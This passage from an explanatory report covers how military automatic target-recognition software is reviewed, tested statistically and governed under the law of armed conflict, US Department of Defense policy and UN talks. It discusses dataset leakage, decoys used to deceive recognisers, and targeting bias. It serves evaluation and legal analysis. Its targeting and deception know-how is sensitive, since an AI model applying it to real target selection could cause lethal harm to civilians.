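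Requiring operators to decide before they see the software's answer also takes time. At ten seconds each, 200 labels an hour would take up more than half of an operator's time. An operator who has already decided may also stick to a wrong answer when the software is right. One compromise is to require a first judgement only for labels that would lead to an attack and for a random sample of the rest, so that supervisors can still measure how often operators and software disagree.

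To give an independent judgement, a reviewer needs independent information. A second analyst who gets the image with the label "launcher" and the morning's intelligence briefing will probably repeat any mistake the first analyst made. An analyst who gets only the image avoids this, but also lacks intelligence that may be correct. He can instead judge only how typical the image is of a launcher and how typical it is of a lorry. Someone else can then combine his answer with the briefing, so that the briefing counts only once.

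If reviewers have to object to every target, and they object as firmly to 95 sound targets as to five bad ones, commanders will learn to ignore them. Their objections are more useful if the reviewers have to name a fact that would change the decision and a way to check it.

### When safeguards add up

Safeguards that are each reasonable can together miss too many targets. Suppose a recogniser reports a target only if two independent sensors agree, and that this rule detects 81% of targets. The recogniser then rejects 5% of these as unfamiliar, and a reviewer wrongly turns down 10% of the rest. This leaves 69% of targets. False alarms fall from 10% with a single sensor to 0.6%, if the reviewer accepts 60% of the wrong labels that reach him.

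That trade-off can be a good one for a list of buildings, because a barracks the system missed today will still be there tomorrow, but missing three missiles in ten could be fatal for a ship under attack. A designer can provide strict settings for fixed sites and faster ones for missile defence, but the faster ones are dangerous when most of the aircraft nearby are friendly, as they were around the Patriot batteries in 2003. The design therefore also has to specify who may switch between the settings and what evidence of an attack that person needs.

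## How should a recogniser be tested, and what does the law require?

Testers should try a recogniser on vehicles, places and weather that its developers didn't use in training, and let a separate team try to deceive it. Even then, 300 independent trials without an error show only that the true error rate is probably below about 1%. The law of armed conflict sets no permitted error rate, but it requires the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

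### Why a random split inflates the score

Developers usually divide one collection of labelled images into a training set and a test set. If they do this at random, many test images will be near-copies of training images.

Suppose a radar records one lorry from 360 directions, one degree apart, and the developers randomly put 70% of the images in the training set. For any test image, there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) that the training set includes at least one of the two images taken one degree to either side. Software that only stored the training images and picked the closest match would identify the lorry correctly almost every time. Its score wouldn't show whether it could recognise another lorry of the same type in a different field.

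If a recogniser is right on 98% of the images that have a near-copy in the training set and on 60% of the others, it scores about 95% in this test. In use there are no near-copies, so its accuracy would be 60%.

To avoid this, developers can put all images of one vehicle, site or flight in the same set, and likewise all 250 frames of a ten-second video. If there are only a few sites, the result depends heavily on which one they hold back for testing, so they can repeat the test with each site held back in turn and report the worst result as well as the average.

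A test set also becomes less reliable each time developers use it. If they compare 50 versions of a recogniser on the same test images, the winner will score highest partly because it happens to suit those images. Shaya used a separate part of the training data to choose between versions, and used each test set only once. An army can go further and test with images that the manufacturer has never had.

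### What to vary and what to report

A careful split prevents copying, but the test images also have to cover the conditions of use. Testers should vary the scene, viewing angle, distance, weather, sensor and vehicles, which may carry nets or unusual loads. Changing one condition at a time lets testers identify the cause of a failure, which wasn't possible in the 2021 Air Force program. They then have to combine conditions, because a real mission may involve snow, a steep angle and poor video together.

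Deception needs a different kind of test because an enemy looks for whatever works. Suppose a recogniser rejects 95 of 100 types of decoy. An enemy who discovers one of the other five will build only that type, so the 95% rate is a poor guide to how the recogniser will perform in a war. A separate team should have time to experiment with decoys, nets and printed patterns. Its report should describe the most successful trick and how long the team took to find it.

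The results should show false alarms and misses separately for each class and condition, with the number of trials behind each figure. Shaya recommends publishing the background-only score, the target-only score, and the gap between the training and test angles next to any accuracy figure. A background-only score far above chance gives a buyer good reason to demand a test at a new site.

A comparison with people is fair only if they have the same images, time and background information as the software. Maven's team had no such baseline. Suppose an analyst and a recogniser each label the same 1,000 images:

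| | Recogniser right | Recogniser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 850 | 60 |
| Analyst wrong | 40 | 50 |

The analyst is wrong on 9% of the images and the recogniser on 11%, which is weak evidence that the analyst is better. Only one of them was right on 100 of the images, the analyst on 60 and the recogniser on 40. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eighteen.

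The table also shows that the analyst and the recogniser were both wrong on 50 images. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about 10. An analyst like this one, checking the recogniser's output using only the same images, would probably catch at most 60 of its 110 errors.

Because operators make the final decision in most systems, testers should also measure how well operators and software perform together. The experiment proposed earlier, which combines misleading briefings with mostly correct labels, could serve as a model.

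### How many trials are enough?

If a recogniser's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials, the limit is 1%, so a recogniser with an error rate of 1% or more would complete them all without an error at most about 5% of the time.

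Every error raises the number of trials required:

| Errors observed | Trials needed for a 1% limit | Trials needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 775 | about 7,750 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials until the result is good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. They also need separate trials for each type of error, for example 300 civilian vehicles to set an upper limit on the false alarm rate and 300 military ones to do the same for the miss rate.

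Suppose the 1% limit must hold in each of 20 conditions, such as five kinds of terrain in each of four seasons. If testers spread 300 trials evenly, each condition gets 15, and no errors in 15 trials is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. Testing the 1% limit in every condition takes 300 trials per condition, or 6,000 in total.

That number is enough if the army will use the recogniser only after it passes in all 20 conditions. If the army instead approves it for whichever conditions it passes, the 5% risk of a lucky pass applies 20 times. A recogniser with an error rate of exactly 1% in every condition would have a 64% chance of passing in at least one. To reduce the overall risk to about 5%, testers would need roughly 600 trials per condition, or 12,000 in total.

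All these figures assume that the trials are independent. The published total for ATRNet-STAR, the Chinese radar collection, is 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that it counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems. The second copy adds no evidence, and another image of the same vehicle adds less than an image of a new one. A standard formula estimates how many independent trials a set of images is worth:

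effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of images per vehicle and r is the correlation between errors on images of the same vehicle. With 30 images of each of 10 lorries and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 images count as about 19 independent trials. If the recogniser makes no errors on them, the upper limit on its error rate is about 15%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

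Most live trials are too small to verify very low error rates. To support a claim that a system wrongly engages fewer than one flight in 20,000, the rate in the earlier Patriot example, testers would need 60,000 error-free trials. A simulator can run that many, but it measures errors only in the conditions its programmers thought to include.

### Monitoring and testing again

A software update can reduce the error rate while creating new errors. Suppose the old version makes 50 errors on 1,000 images and the new one makes 40. The update may have corrected 35 errors and introduced 25 others. If most of the new errors are ambulances labelled as armoured carriers, the update has made the recogniser more dangerous. Testers therefore have to compare the versions image by image. They can't count the old version's 6,000 trials towards the new version unless engineers show that the change doesn't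 affect recognition.

An unchanged recogniser needs further tests too, because seasons, equipment and people's behaviour change around it. Monitoring its output can reveal a sudden rise in "unknown" labels, but it can't show how many of the confident labels are wrong. To count those errors, somebody has to find out what the objects were. After a strike, this information comes mainly from damage assessments and investigations of civilian harm. An army that doesn't investigate reports of civilian deaths will have poor data on its recogniser's worst mistakes.

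### Distinction, doubt and precaution

The main rules on recognition are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, summarises several of them. Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a war must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may attack only the military ones. They also may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. These rules are also part of customary law, so they bind states that haven't ratified the treaty, such as the United States.

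The Protocol also requires anyone planning an attack, when in doubt, to consider a person a civilian and to presume that a normally civilian building, such as a house or school, is not in military use. States read these rules differently. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it stated that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override his duty to protect his troops. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military.

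The 1988 order to label aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" treated unidentified aircraft as hostile, the opposite of the Protocol's default. Its rules wouldn't strictly have applied to the airliner, since they protect civilians on land and the United States had not ratified the treaty. But a recogniser used against vehicles or buildings needs the Protocol's default, so it must never count "unknown" as "hostile".

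The legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt helps only if someone has a doubt. The people who reviewed the school in Minab reportedly remained confident that it was military. An overconfident classifier can also hide the doubt that should protect unfamiliar objects. Calibration and open-set rejection have legal as well as technical value because they can reveal that doubt.

The rules on precautions apply even when nobody is in doubt. Armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that targets are military, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. SIPRI says these duties begin long before the attack and arguably cover the choice of training data. In a blog post, its researchers Bruun and Bo conclude that reducing bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice.

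### How bias can break these rules

SIPRI interviewed five experts and held a workshop with 15, who discussed imaginary weapons and decision aids. Its report covers bias in the social sense and describes two ways such bias could lead to unlawful harm.

Software may wrongly label a civilian or civilian building as a target. For example, it may treat a prepaid phone as a sign of a fighter in a place where migrant workers commonly use them, or a local religious gathering as activity at a command post. It may also classify a person's failure to respond as hostile when the person has a sensory impairment. Attacking the mislabelled person or building could violate the principle of distinction, and acting on the label without further checks could violate the duty to verify targets.

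One of the workshop's cases was an armed drone that would not attack anyone with both arms above his head. Gestures of surrender differ between cultures, and there are few recordings of them to train on. The participants broadly agreed that it would be unlawful to attack people with a weapon that can't recognise local ways of surrendering.

In the second, software fails to detect civilians near a target. This matters for proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities in a population can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. Suppose software detects 95% of people without disabilities but only 60% of those with them. Among 1,000 civilians, the same software would miss 106 before the war and 155 during it. A commander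 who relied on its count would increasingly underestimate the harm.

A biased error isn't automatically a violation. Under the rules of distinction and proportionality, SIPRI says much depends on whether people could or should have foreseen the bias. Under the rule of precautions, a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough for a violation. If a test shows that a recogniser often mistakes hunters for fighters, its users can no longer claim that they couldn't have foreseen such mistakes. Not testing in order to avoid this knowledge might itself be negligent.

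Most of the consulted experts wanted to keep AI-based autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores, rather than buildings that become targets because of how they are used. They also suggested checking for bias during weapons reviews, in which governments examine whether a new weapon is lawful. More representative data would also help, although collecting it may require more surveillance of the local population.

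SIPRI's analysis helps identify which rule applies to which error, but its examples are hypothetical and don't show how often such errors occur. Legal experts also disagree on some of the rules. For example, they disagree on whether the ban on "adverse distinction" (discrimination by race, sex or similar criteria) covers attacks or only the treatment of people in an army's power.

### A reasonable person or something stricter?

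The law doesn't specify how certain an attacker must be. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant. This standard allows for honest mistakes. It is close to Heller's proposal that a weapon should comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would.

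The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people, however accurate the weapons are. Some experts cited by SIPRI argue that the law requires a judgement about each individual, which a general target profile can't provide. Others reply that the law leaves armed forces broad discretion in drawing up such profiles. Even on that view, an unreasonable profile that causes foreseeable, systematic errors may be unlawful.

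Holding machines to a stricter standard than soldiers can lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 5 of every 100 civilians they meet and a machine wrongly attacks 3. A rule that allows no more than 1 would keep the soldiers in place and lead to two more wrong attacks per 100 civilians. But this comparison assumes that someone has measured both rates in the same situation. A commander can also read a machine's test results before deploying it, but he can't know a soldier's next mistake in advance.

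The duty to do everything feasible narrows the dispute, because it already requires more where technology makes more possible. If a machine can safely wait or take a second image, its users will find it hard to justify an attack without doing so, even if a frightened soldier could not have waited. But the law sets no percentage that an engineer could write into a specification.

### The American directive and its revision

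The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must be realistic and cover adversaries who adapt. The armed forces must monitor a weapon after introducing it and retest it when changes to its design or surroundings make that necessary. They must also take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias in AI.

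These requirements match much of what good testing involves, but the directive doesn't specify a maximum error rate or a number of trials. It also doesn't require results by class and condition, background-only controls or a human baseline. It assigns an official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so figures may exist in other documents. It says that reducing failures to acceptable levels "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk".

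Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A substantial change in the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures requires a new review. Before use, the developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly. Quick reprogramming could conflict with thorough testing, since a correction that takes a day to write may need thousands of trials.

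The senior review doesn't apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles. This exemption seems to cover air-defence systems like Patriot, but they must still meet testing requirements. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may leave out software that only proposes targets. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the American research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026) argues for a more limited update of the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

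According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an updated text. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the memorandum also restricts the use of AI to "embed ideological bias" against Americans, which is a different problem from mistaking a civilian for a target.

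In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised, unpublished doctrine on choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

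### Cuts to the civilian-harm programme

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian casualties. According to the website Just Security, the plan called for more than 100 actions over four years, including the creation of specialist teams at the regional commands and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Such teams could provide the independent review needed for doubtful targets and the field reports needed for testing.

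The DoW Office of Inspector General assessed the plan in its *Evaluation of the DoW’s Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), dated 13 May. (DoW stands for Department of War, a secondary name the department has used since September 2025.) According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the inspector general found that the department had made progress until early 2025, but that officials had since been effectively shutting down parts of the plan. Because Congress requires the programme, the cuts may violate federal law.

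The Intercept (2026) reported that the military had also stopped funding a database of civilian harm. A former head of harm assessment at the centre called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that understated the damage. The programme still existed in July, but The Intercept described it as sidelined and short of its former staff numbers. Before the cuts, the centre had employed 40 civilians and given basic training to 212 people from the regional commands and other agencies.

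The Pentagon added material on reducing civilian harm to its targeting doctrine while cutting the staff who could apply it. Fewer investigators may mean fewer recorded mistakes, so a fall in official casualty figures would not by itself show that recognition had improved.

### Bias in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and bias has come up repeatedly. SIPRI reports that nine states, including Austria, Canada and Germany, jointly warned that data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities. Ireland proposed that future rules include positive obligations on bias. As of 2025, however, the documents adopted at the end of meetings did not reflect the issue.

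A group of government experts later agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but didn't decide whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Press accounts don't mention any wording on bias in these elements, so it is unclear whether Ireland's proposal had any effect.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

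Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The existing law of armed conflict still applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime. Supporters of an obligation on bias have until 2028 to get one into the text, but the treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block it.
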